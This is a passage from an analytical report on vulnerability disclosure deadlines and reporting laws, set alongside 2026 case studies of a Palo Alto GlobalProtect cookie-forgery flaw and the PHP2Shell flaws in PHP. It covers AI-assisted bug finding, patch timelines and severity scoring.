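Some intruders also leave little evidence. The Hacker News' *PEERSTITCH Malware Deployed via FortiOS Flaw Bypasses Checks on Tagged VPN Sessions* (2026) describes attackers who used a FortiOS flaw, for which a patch already existed, to install a program that stays in the firewall's memory. Such a program normally disappears when the device restarts, and a firmware update usually restarts it. A customer who followed Fortinet's advice in October may therefore have removed an intruder's program along with the best evidence of it.

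## Disclosure deadlines and the laws on reporting

Fortinet could choose the dates of its October updates and November advisories because its own staff had found many of the flaws, and nobody outside the company was waiting to publish those. An outside researcher who reports a flaw normally sets a date for publishing it. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, both announced that they would give vendors less time because AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaws.

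### How a finder and a vendor agree on a date

The finder sends the vendor a private report, usually with steps that reproduce the flaw and the date the finder plans to publish. The vendor checks the report, decides how serious the flaw is and estimates when it can release a fix. If it needs more time than the deadline allows, it asks for an extension. Usually no contract binds either side. The finder's main leverage is the threat to publish, and the vendor can offer credit, cooperation and sometimes a reward.

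Vendors set their own terms for disclosure. Fortinet, for example, promises anyone who reports a flaw a plan for the fix and its publication, but asks them to keep the flaw strictly confidential until customers can get the fix. It sets no limit on how long that may take, so a finder with a fixed deadline can't fully agree to the request.

When a vendor finds a flaw in its own product, no outside finder sets a deadline. Fortinet's policy is to publish the flaws it fixes, including those its staff found, but the policy sets no time limit for fixing them. Fortinet fixes critical and high-severity flaws in nearly all supported versions, medium-severity ones in the current and previous versions, and low-severity ones only in the latest. If any of the October flaws were among the test results Fortinet reported on 30 June, an outside finder with a 90-day deadline would have published them by 28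 September, more than three weeks before the fix.

Fortinet publishes its advisories on the second Tuesday of each month, and Palo Alto Networks' regular batches from May to September all came out on the second Wednesday. A fixed day helps customers plan staff and downtime, but a vendor that keeps strictly to it may hold back a finished fix for weeks. Fortinet therefore allows itself to disclose critical flaws at other times, and to warn customers about a flaw under attack before all the patches are ready.

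### The finders' policies

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a *90+30 policy*, which gave a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that customers had time to install it. A fix on day 47 therefore meant publication on day 77. A vendor that was nearly finished could ask for up to 14 more days.

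On 13 November Project Zero abolished the 30-day wait and the extensions. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Flaws under attack have a seven-day deadline instead. Project Zero may publish early if others have revealed the details or the vendor asks it to, and it will still make rare exceptions for hardware flaws.

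For now, the new rule gives customers of fast vendors more time to install a fix before Project Zero publishes the details. If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. Under the old rule, it would have published them on day 50. If a vendor takes 85 days, its customers get five days instead of 30. From 2028, customers of all vendors will have less than 30 days.

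Since July 2025, Project Zero has also given the public early notice of its reports. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details, as Willis (2025) explained when the trial began. The aim is to help companies that build on other people's software, such as a firewall maker that uses an open-source component, prepare for a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the idea (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

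One risk is that attackers could use the notice to decide where to look. On 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's "Image Frameworks" with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Such a vague hint was of little use in 2025, but it is more useful to someone who can have an AI model search the whole component for a few hundred dollars.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, takes reports of security flaws and contacts vendors on the finders' behalf. Its standard practice has long been to disclose a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may disclose earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when a flaw is under attack or when fixing it requires a change to a technical standard.

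Anthropic currently allows 90 days before it discloses a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. For a flaw under attack, the deadline is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If a fix comes out before the deadline, Anthropic aims to publish the flaw at that point, but generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days.

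The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic itself discovers in open-source software and in closed products it has permission to test. A firewall maker that uses Claude to scan its own code still sets its own disclosure dates.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attack does, but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but a maintainer with 20 reports and time to fix five has to choose, and Anthropic's policy at least puts the dangerous ones first. Project Zero can ignore this problem more easily because it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

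They also disagree about whether to withhold details of a flaw after it is fixed. Silvanovich thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting to publish the details only creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic has shortened its wait from 45 days to 30 but still considers it useful, as Fortinet did when it withheld details in October.

OpenAI has no fixed disclosure deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes a flaw only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent for several reasons, including attacks on the flaw and a vendor that doesn't respond or isn't working hard enough on a fix. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that OpenAI had since drawn up a five-stage plan for handling such flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of them first.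 This approach suits overworked maintainers, but it doesn't put slow vendors under the pressure of a disclosure deadline.

### What the EU and the US require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Under the adopted text, this duty starts on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the act's other rules, and covers products already on the market. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

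The maker files these reports on a single online platform. They go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national computer security incident response team in the country where the maker has its main EU base. The maker must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that government agencies would hold an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and hackers could steal. Under the adopted text, a national team may delay, for security reasons, sharing a report with other countries. This reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove the risk of misuse or theft.

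The duty does not apply to a flaw that a vendor's AI scan finds and nobody is attacking. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to fix flaws "without delay", but the act does not set a number of days. They will also have to publish information about a flaw once they release the fix. In justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix, so a delay like Fortinet's would have to fit that exception.

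The main US deadlines apply to customers. CISA's June 2026 directive covers federal civilian agencies and sets deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade, depending on risk. According to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, the three-day deadline applies if the device faces the public internet, the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and attackers can either automate the attack or gain full control. Agencies then have three days, including weekends, to install the fix, switch the system off or take it off the internet. Previously, CISA set a separate deadline for each flaw in the catalogue, usually 14 to 21 days.

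Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, to adopt the whole system. But CISA was already setting short deadlines in October. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away.

### One flaw under each rule

Suppose an AI model finds the password reset flaw in the invented VPN gateway on 1 March 2027, and the finder reports it to the vendor the same day. The flaw is critical, and the vendor permits outsiders to test the product. The rules announced in November will be in force by then. The table shows when the details become public if the vendor releases a fix on 24 March, and if it releases no fix.

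| Who finds or handles the flaw | Fix on 24 March | No fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old 90+30 rule | 23 April | 30 May |
| Project Zero, 60-day rule | 30 April | 30 April |
| CERT/CC | By 15 April | 15 April |
| Anthropic | 24 March; full details 23 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
| OpenAI | When the vendor agrees | No set date |
| Vendor, with Fortinet's monthly cycle | By 13 April | No set date |
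| Vendor, with Palo Alto Networks' monthly cycle | By 14 April | No set date |

Many customers would still be exposed on all of these dates. Zou cites an industry average of 55 days to install a patch, which would put installation on 18 May. Palo Alto Networks uses that figure to promote its virtual patches, so it may be too high. But a customer who took only 40 days would install the fix on 3 May, after Project Zero had published the details.

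The dates are much closer together if the vendor learns on 10 March that attackers are already using the flaw. The next table shows the dates if the finders count their seven days from that day and CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue when the fix comes out.

| What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|
| Vendor sends the EU early warning | 11 March |
| Vendor sends the fuller EU notification | 13 March |
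| Project Zero's or Anthropic's seven-day deadline ends | 17 March |
| Vendor releases the fix | 24 March |
| US agencies finish the most urgent repairs | 27 March |
| Vendor sends the final EU report | 7 April |

The vendor would miss the seven-day deadline by a week. Anthropic could grant it the extra week. If it didn't, the flaw would be public from 17 March and customers would have no patch until 24 March. Publication would at least let them switch the gateway off or watch it for intruders, which they can't do if only the attackers know about the flaw. Some agencies would be patching at the weekend, because 27 March is a Saturday.

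### Why finders want shorter deadlines

A long deadline makes sense only if the flaw stays secret until the fix is out. Anthropic argues that this was a reasonable assumption when people found flaws by hand, but that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's scan. It reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. In Zou's data, 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings had already appeared in public sources, most of them two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. The early part of that range falls within a 30-day deadline, so even the new rules could be too slow for some flaws.

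Vendors have also mostly met their deadlines. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it has since updated, reports that by 29 July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch. It counts the other 95.5% as fixed within the deadline. Since early 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85%. These figures suggest that vendors take firm deadlines seriously, but they don't show how many fixes would have met a 30-day deadline.

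Large vendors can also fix flaws in less than 90 days. Palo Alto Networks fixed the flaws in its May batch that Mythos had found within 36 days of starting to test the model. Anthropic points out that models can help write the fixes too. If a vendor needs only five weeks, a 90-day deadline may just let it put off the work.

However, deadlines only work if the finder keeps to them. In June, VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it still had overdue critical and high-severity reports. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and plans to start publishing these reports in January.

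### Why maintainers need more time

Reports are arriving much faster. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects, helped find and fix just over 10,000 flaws between 2016 and August 2023. NOVA reported more than that in two months. Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. It can no longer discuss with each vendor whether a flaw is really fixed, which is one reason its new deadline has so few exceptions.

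The backlog is clearest in figures that Anthropic published on its dashboard for open-source software on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws or candidates |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
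| Fixed | 629 |

The dashboard counted fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reports, or about 12%. That is nearly three times the 217 that VulnCheck found marked as fixed in the ledger. Many of the unfixed reports were recent, so the share should rise. Projects received seven or eight reports each on average, but they differ widely in how many they can handle. A project with paid staff may cope with 50, while a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends may struggle with three.

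The table also shows a backlog at Anthropic. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after review. Some may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The 30-day deadline starts only when the maintainer gets the report, so no deadline applies while a flaw is in Anthropic's queue. If rediscovery makes it dangerous for a maintainer to take 90 days, it is just as dangerous for a confirmed flaw to wait in that queue.

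A difficult fix can take more than 30 days, even with plenty of help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, security companies and others on critical flaws in the language. A 30-day deadline would have forced publication before the work was finished, but word of the flaws leaked before the fix was out, so two months was also too long to keep them secret.

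Hurried fixes can also fail, and a review can miss the mistakes, as happened in Agarwal's campaign. A bad fix to a firewall can leave the flaw open or cut off a hospital's network, and customers who have had either problem will wait longer before installing the next fix. A vendor that supports many versions, such as Palo Alto Networks, also has to test the fix in each one.

Vendors also told Project Zero that if its deadline were much shorter than everyone else's, they would prioritize the flaws it reported, even when others were more serious. They said some vendors might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero shortened its deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

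The right deadline depends largely on whether a shorter one makes the fix arrive sooner. If a maintainer needs 60 days regardless, a 30-day deadline leaves the flaw public and unpatched for 30 days, whereas under a 90-day deadline attackers would have to find it themselves. But if a vendor works faster to meet the deadline and finishes in 30 days instead of 60, customers get the fix a month earlier. Large firewall makers have the staff to speed up, so a short deadline is probably right for their own code. It's much harder to justify for volunteers, unless the finders also help with the fixes. This difference matters to firewall makers too, because their products contain software that volunteers maintain.

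### Clearinghouses and free scans

Vulnerability clearinghouses, such as Unit 42's partners Lightwell and Akrites, pass reports from the people who find flaws to those who have to fix them. If five companies scan the same library, a clearinghouse can combine their reports, remove duplicates and send the most urgent ones first. This saves the maintainer a lot of reading, but somebody still has to write and test each fix. A clearinghouse also keeps details of many unfixed flaws in one place, much like the EU's reporting platform, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

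AI companies also offer help directly. OpenAI launched an open-source programme called Patch the Planet in June (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Anthropic's OSS Scanner periodically scans important open-source projects for free if their maintainers apply. Eligible maintainers can also get six free months of Anthropic's Claude Ultra subscription. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with the maintainer before sending a large number of reports.

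OSS Scanner gives small projects the kind of scan that large vendors pay for, but maintainers have more to read because nobody checks its reports before they receive them. Anthropic has exempted such unreviewed findings from its new deadlines. A suggested patch probably helps more than another report, if someone who knows the project has time to check it.

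## The GlobalProtect flaw attacked four days after its advisory

CVE-2026-0257 is a flaw in GlobalProtect, the VPN built into Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, that let a stranger join the VPN without a password. The company credits its own staff with finding the flaw, so it could choose when to announce it without a deadline from an outside finder. It disclosed the flaw on 13 May 2026 as part of that month's unusually large batch, and the first known attack came on 17 May.

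### A cookie that anyone could write

GlobalProtect can let employees reconnect without logging in each time. After a successful login, the firewall gives the employee's computer a cookie, a small piece of data that the computer sends next time instead of a password. The cookie contains the user's name, the time of issue and a few facts about the computer. It replaces the whole login, including any code sent to a phone, so an attacker with a forged cookie needs neither the password nor the code.

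The firewall encrypted these cookies using a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Being able to decrypt a message therefore doesn't show who wrote it. The security company Rapid7 (2026) examined the program and found that the firewall treated any cookie it could decrypt as one it had issued, without checking who had made it.

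Anyone who obtained the public key could therefore make a cookie for any user. The key comes from a certificate, a file that a server normally shows to visitors to prove its identity. Some customers used the same certificate for the cookies and another feature, such as the VPN's web page, which exposed the key to outsiders. The cookie feature is off by default, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't say how many customers had turned it on with a shared certificate.

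The fix lets the firewall check that it issued a cookie. The firewall now adds a short code to each cookie. It calculates this code, called an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), from the cookie's contents and a secret key. When the cookie comes back, the firewall repeats the calculation and rejects the cookie if the codes differ. Someone who has only the public key can't produce the right code. Old cookies have no code, so every employee has to log in again after the upgrade.

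That makes a gradual upgrade awkward, because an upgraded firewall rejects cookies from one that still runs the old software. Palo Alto Networks therefore lets customers switch the new check off until they have upgraded every firewall. A firewall in this state runs a patched version but still accepts the old kind of cookie. If an administrator forgets to switch the check back on, an audit by version number would wrongly count the firewall as safe.

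### Why older tools would probably miss it

This is a protocol bug, much like the invented password page that never checked whether the user had completed the previous step. It doesn't corrupt memory. If a fuzzer sent millions of malformed cookies, the firewall would correctly reject them. Even if the fuzzer somehow produced a valid forgery, the firewall would record an ordinary successful login and keep running.

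The function names in Rapid7's excerpt suggest that the program is written in Go, so even a thorough search for memory errors would probably have found little. A static analysis tool could have a rule about decrypting data without checking its origin, but it would also have to account for the firewall accepting this data in place of a password. A person or a language model can work that out by reading the login code. The mistake was in all four supported branches of PAN-OS, so earlier reviews had either missed it or had not covered that code.

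### Twelve days of attacks before the public warning

The table gives the main dates in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Palo Alto Networks publishes the flaw with a score of 4.7 |
| 17 May | Rapid7's earliest observed attack |
| 21 May | Second wave of attacks |
| 28 May | Planned release date for eight delayed PAN-OS versions |
| 29 May | Palo Alto Networks raises the score to 7.8; CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue; Rapid7 publishes its analysis and a test script |
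| 1 June | Deadline for US federal agencies |
| June | Ransomware groups start using the flaw |

Rapid7, which monitors its customers' networks for signs of attack, began investigating after an alert stamped 01:51 UTC on 18 May, still the evening of 17 May in the United States. Someone had used a cookie to log in as a local administrator at several unrelated organisations, each time from the same hosting company. Rapid7's analysts checked the firewalls' settings, found the dangerous combination and concluded that this flaw was the likely cause. They later forged a cookie themselves and confirmed that it worked.

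At eight of the ten affected customers, the firewall accepted the forged cookie but no full VPN session followed. In the second wave, some firewalls gave the attacker an address on the internal network. Rapid7 saw no sign that the attacker moved on to other machines. Both waves used the same false hardware address, so Rapid7 thinks one attacker was probably behind both.

An attacker who gets in and leaves at once may be testing which firewalls are vulnerable, either to return later or to sell the access. The eight cases therefore aren't reassuring, although they mean that "exploited" covered very different amounts of harm. Ten customers of one company also can't show how widespread the attacks were. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research arm, lists nine internet addresses linked to attacks before 29 May, including five that Rapid7 doesn't list. It too found that only a small share of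 the targeted devices had opened a VPN session.

The first attacker acted 12 days before Rapid7 published its script, so the attack did not come from public exploit code. The advisory may have revealed enough to work out the attack. It warned customers not to share the cookie certificate with other features, and Rapid7 calls the certificate condition "a significant clue". Fortinet avoided this risk in October by withholding specific workarounds and other details. The attacker could also have compared the old and new versions of the software, or have known about the flaw before 13 May, though no evidence of earlier attacks has appeared.

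Four days is close to the average of 4.76 days that Fortinet's researchers measured before models like Mythos existed, so the speed alone is no reason to think the attacker used AI.

For most customers, the warning came on Friday 29 May. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0257 (GCVE-0-2026-0257)* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry, shows that Palo Alto Networks changed the flaw's exploitation status at 17:15 UTC that day. CISA listed the flaw within hours and gave federal agencies until Monday to act, rather than the two or three weeks it usually allowed at the time. (Unit 42 gives the listing date as 13 May, which is wrong.) Neither Rapid7 nor Palo Alto Networks says when Rapid7 shared what it had seen, so it's unclear who could have warned customers sooner.

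Rapid7's script lets administrators test their own firewalls, but anyone can run it against someone else's. Unit 42 advised customers to search their logs for traces of the script, which suggests the team expected attackers to use it.

### How a 7.8 became a 4.7

The flaw's technical rating was 7.8 from the start. The score published on 13 May was only 4.7 (medium severity) because nobody had reported any attacks. That reduction no longer applied on 29 May, once the company had acknowledged attacks.

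Few readers could have seen this at the time. The original catalogue entry, MITRE's *PAN-OS* (2026), gives 4.7 as the base score, where readers would expect the technical rating. Software that ranks flaws by base score would have put this one well below its technical severity. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 0257* (2026), which records changes to the entry, shows that a third score, 9.1 under the older version 3.1 of the scale, appeared only on 29 May. This fits NIST's policy of concentrating on flaws that attackers are known to use, which means a second opinion tends to come after the attacks have started.

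Many organisations set patching deadlines by severity. Suppose a hospital allows 7 days for critical flaws, 30 for high and 90 for medium. The table shows its deadline for this flaw under each of the three scores, counting from 13 May.

| Score | Severity | Hospital's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | Medium | 11 August |
| 7.8 | High | 12 June |
| 9.1 | Critical | 20 May |

None of these deadlines falls before the first attack, but the deadline for a critical score falls just before the second wave. With a medium score, the hospital could follow its own rules and stay exposed for almost three months, unless somebody noticed the 29 May change and set an earlier deadline.

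Public agencies also concentrated on the flaws with higher scores. On 13 May the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) highlighted the three flaws in the batch that Palo Alto Networks had rated high. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS* (2026) covered the same three the next day. On 31 May, two weeks after the first attack, the agency's *Critical Vulnerability in Palo Alto Networks Products* (2026) alerted readers to the GlobalProtect flaw, calling it critical and using the score of 9.1.

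The technical rating of 7.8 would have been a better guide for customers than the lower original score. The vendor lowered the score because there had been no attacks, but customers rely on it most in the weeks after publication, when publication itself has made attacks more likely. The lower score was defensible in one respect, because a vendor that publishes more than 20 CVEs in a day has to help customers decide which to fix first, and this flaw affected only firewalls with particular settings.

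### Which customers had a fix on 17 May

Klarich wrote on 13 May that patches were available for every product customers run themselves. For this flaw, that was true only in that some versions of PAN-OS had a patch. Palo Alto Networks lists 17 fixed versions across four branches. The company's undated change log records later updates to the release timeline for 11 of them. The other six had probably come out by 13 May, although this is an inference from the log.

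| PAN-OS branch | Probably available on 17 May | Release timeline updated later |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | None | 12.1.4-h6, 12.1.7 |
| 11.2 | None | 11.2.4-h17, 11.2.12, 11.2.7-h14, 11.2.10-h7 |
| 11.1 | 11.1.4-h33, 11.1.6-h32, 11.1.10-h25, 11.1.13-h5 | 11.1.7-h6, 11.1.15 |
| 10.2 | 10.2.10-h36, 10.2.18-h6 | 10.2.7-h34, 10.2.13-h21, 10.2.16-h7 |

The evidence is best for the 11.1 branch. *Four PAN-OS CVEs, One Hotfix* (Church, 2026), a consultant's post from 13 May, reports that fixes for the three high-severity flaws were available that day for the four 11.1 versions in the table's middle column. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0265*, the advisory for one of those flaws, lists the same fixed versions for the 11.1 and 10.2 branches as the GlobalProtect advisory, so installing one of those versions fixed both flaws.

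The sources conflict on 10.2. The change log suggests that two fixed versions were ready, but a customer wrote on the company's forum in mid-May that 10.2 had no fix yet for CVE-2026-0265 (*11.2.10-h6 details??*, 2026). If that is correct, 10.2 probably had no fix for the GlobalProtect flaw either.

Customers on the two newest branches seem to have been worst off. Church gives 28 May as the planned date for eight delayed releases, including 12.1.7, 11.2.12 and the fix for the 11.2.4 line. The other three releases in the table's last column have no known dates. Palo Alto Networks appears to have made two of them separately after the main batch, because its *PAN-OS 12.1.4-h6 Addressed Issues* and *PAN-OS 11.2.7-h14 Addressed Issues* each list only the GlobalProtect fix. Any of the three could have come out by 17 May, so the entry "None" is probably correct but not certain.

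Some customers who upgraded quickly were still exposed. On 13 May, a customer on the 12.1.4 line could install 12.1.4-h5, which fixed the three high-severity flaws and another that attackers were already using. But the catalogue entry lists that version as still vulnerable to the GlobalProtect flaw. The same was true of 11.2.10-h6. These customers had to interrupt their VPN again for a flaw with a medium score, soon after an urgent upgrade that they might reasonably have thought covered the whole batch.

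Customers could protect themselves without a patch by creating a separate certificate for the cookies or switching the cookies off, both of which were in the advisory from 13 May. Either measure would have stopped the attacks, though it would have meant some work or more frequent logins. A certificate that had once served another feature was unsafe even after the customer stopped sharing it, because outsiders might already have copied its public key. Customers would know to take these steps only if they had read the advisory, and the flaw was rated medium severity.

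Prisma Access, Palo Alto Networks' hosted version of the VPN, also had the flaw. The company said it was upgrading Prisma Access customers on a schedule, so even those with nothing to install may have remained exposed after the details were public.

### Ransomware from June onwards

The attacks became much more damaging after May. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gangs have been exploiting Palo Alto GlobalProtect VPN flaw since June*, reported that several ransomware groups had used the flaw to open VPN sessions and break into company networks. Poireault (2026), in *Old Palo Alto VPN Vulnerability Remains a Target for Ransomware Groups*, named two of them, Qilin and Settra, citing findings by the security company ReliaQuest. Unit 42 named a third, INC, and reported investigations in 11 industries, including healthcare, government and energy.

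After getting in, the intruders typically explored the network, stole credentials and data, and installed ransomware. In one case, they reached the system that manages the victim's virtual machines and stole passwords from there, so security programs inside those machines could not detect the theft. Neither Rapid7 nor Unit 42 links the attacker from May to these groups.

Poireault's report appeared on 12 October, 137 days after the planned date for the last fixes and about two and a half times the 55 days that Zou cites as the industry average for installing a patch. By then the delay was mainly on the customers' side. Unit 42's statement that fixes had been available "since May 2026" is fair for the victims of these later attacks. But the exact date in May mattered a great deal for the customers attacked on 17 and 21 May, before the last fixes were due.

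### Did AI find the flaw?

Palo Alto Networks credits its "internal security research teams" with the discovery, and the catalogue entry also lists the source as internal. Those teams could have used an AI model or read the code themselves, so the credit doesn't establish whether AI found the flaw. It is somewhat more likely than not that AI did, since Klarich said that AI models produced most of the findings in the May batch and that they were good at following an application's logic.

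The CVE number doesn't establish whether AI found the flaw. Palo Alto Networks reserved it on 3 November 2025, five months before it began testing Mythos, but vendors often reserve numbers in blocks before they have flaws to assign them to. Credits to outside researchers can be ambiguous too. Church notes that CVE-2026-0265, another way around a PAN-OS login check, was credited to a researcher at Hacktron AI, which makes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The researcher may have used AI, but could also have found the flaw by hand.

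If AI did find the GlobalProtect flaw, the scan did what the company wanted by uncovering a logic bug that affected every supported branch before any known attack. But customers on the 11.2 and 12.1 branches lost much of that lead, because the company published the flaw when most or all of them had no fix available. If the company had withheld the details until 28 May, attackers would have had to find the flaw independently or work it out from the fixed 11.1 versions. Customers would also have gone two more weeks without knowing about the workaround, so the delay would have helped only if attackers had needed longer than that.

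If people found the flaw without AI, the case is no evidence that AI scans catch logic bugs. It might count slightly against the scans, since the company's models had also scanned PAN-OS and may have missed the flaw. AI could still have made the outcome worse by adding to the batch of CVEs. In a usual month, with fewer than five CVEs to read, more administrators might have noticed a medium-severity flaw in their VPN and changed the certificate before 17 May.

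## PHP2Shell: a flaw in shared software reaches firewalls

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites and by the administration pages of some firewalls. Palo Alto Networks wrote GlobalProtect itself, so it could correct the cookie check and choose when to announce that flaw, but it had no such control over PHP2Shell. The PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Firewall owners had to wait for their vendors to build the fixes into new firmware, and attackers broke into some of the firewalls in the meantime.

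### Two mistakes in handling failed requests

A web server that runs PHP answers one request after another, and PHP has to clean up its memory between them. Both flaws are memory-safety bugs in how PHP handles failed requests. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the first, CVE-2026-109618. PHP limits how much memory each request may use, and a request that reached the limit at the wrong moment could make PHP leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid.

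The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, appears after a fatal error, when PHP could keep using a reference to memory it had already released. If a later request filled that memory with an attacker's data, PHP might act on that data as its own.

The attacker doesn't need an account. In the most exposed setup, PHP processes the request before the website's own code can check who sent it. The PHP project rated both flaws 9.2. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11 as affected.

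### What PHP's developers knew in 2024

The history of the first flaw goes back to PHP's 2024 security audit, its first by outsiders in several years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation of why no fix followed. Every solution the developers considered could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force the developers of many separate extensions to change their code at the same time.

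The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy with other work. Attempts to fix the flaw stalled and restarted over months.

The delay is understandable, since a team with little time will usually fix a flaw that attackers can clearly use before one that seems hard to exploit. PHP's developers lacked proof that this flaw was dangerous enough to justify breaking other people's software, and that was a bigger obstacle to fixing it than finding it was.

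### What the models did and what people did

That proof came on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the problem. Calif was auditing PHP's source code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI funded the audit through Patch the Planet. The PHP Foundation says the reports showed the full impact, and its security staff made the fix their top priority from that day.

OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more restrained, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. On social media, it also credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit.

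Each company has an interest in its own version, since OpenAI sells models and Calif sells expertise. People seem to have chosen where to look, and the model helped them search. It's hard to divide the credit more precisely because nobody has reported giving the same model the same code without Calif's guidance. For CVE-2026-109618, the main advance since 2024 was showing that an attacker could run code.

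Google's Wiz team said it found the flaws independently some weeks later, using its own Wiz Atlas system, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Greig also lists OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits among those who found them in audits. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes instead that OpenAI and Wiz verified Calif's findings. If Wiz's account is right, a second team rediscovered the flaws before the fix was ready, partly with the same model, which an attacker could also have rented.

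PHP's advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI, but none from Palo Alto Networks, which had scanned its whole product range by May. PHP was part of PAN-OS, so either the company's early scans left PHP out, they missed these two flaws, or the company found the flaws and received no credit.

### How word got out

The fix came 71 days after Calif's report. The companies involved kept the flaws secret for almost all of that time, but rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and helped other people trying to build an exploit. The PHP Foundation looked at several of their attempts on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

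The project brought its announcement forward by one day but could not release the fixes at once because it was still packaging them. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix, which it had received under embargo. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

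Attack attempts had already begun by then. OffSeq runs decoy servers that record what attackers send, and one of them received a request that looked like an exploit about 16 hours before the official release. In the first 48 hours, nine internet addresses sent such requests. The decoys could not be broken into, so these records show attempts but not whether the tools would have worked. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several other security companies also saw attempts before the patches.

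Britain's NCSC and the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites. The leak probably caused much of this disruption. But Chainguard's early release gave attackers a lead of hours at most over operators of ordinary web servers. Owners of firewalls and similar devices had to wait days or weeks for a patch after all the details were public.

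### Why a firewall contains PHP

Administrators usually change a firewall's rules through web pages that the firewall produces. A vendor can save a lot of work by writing these pages in an existing language such as PHP. In PAN-OS, PHP2Shell affected the management pages and a related interface that other programs use to change settings. It also affected Panorama, which administrators use to control many firewalls at once.

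Suppose the invented hospital runs both its website and its firewall on software that contains PHP. If its web server uses Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, the hospital could install the fix by 22 October. It can't do the same on the firewall, because the vendor supplies the firmware as a single closed package and customers can't replace one component inside it. The hospital has to wait for the vendor to release a new version.

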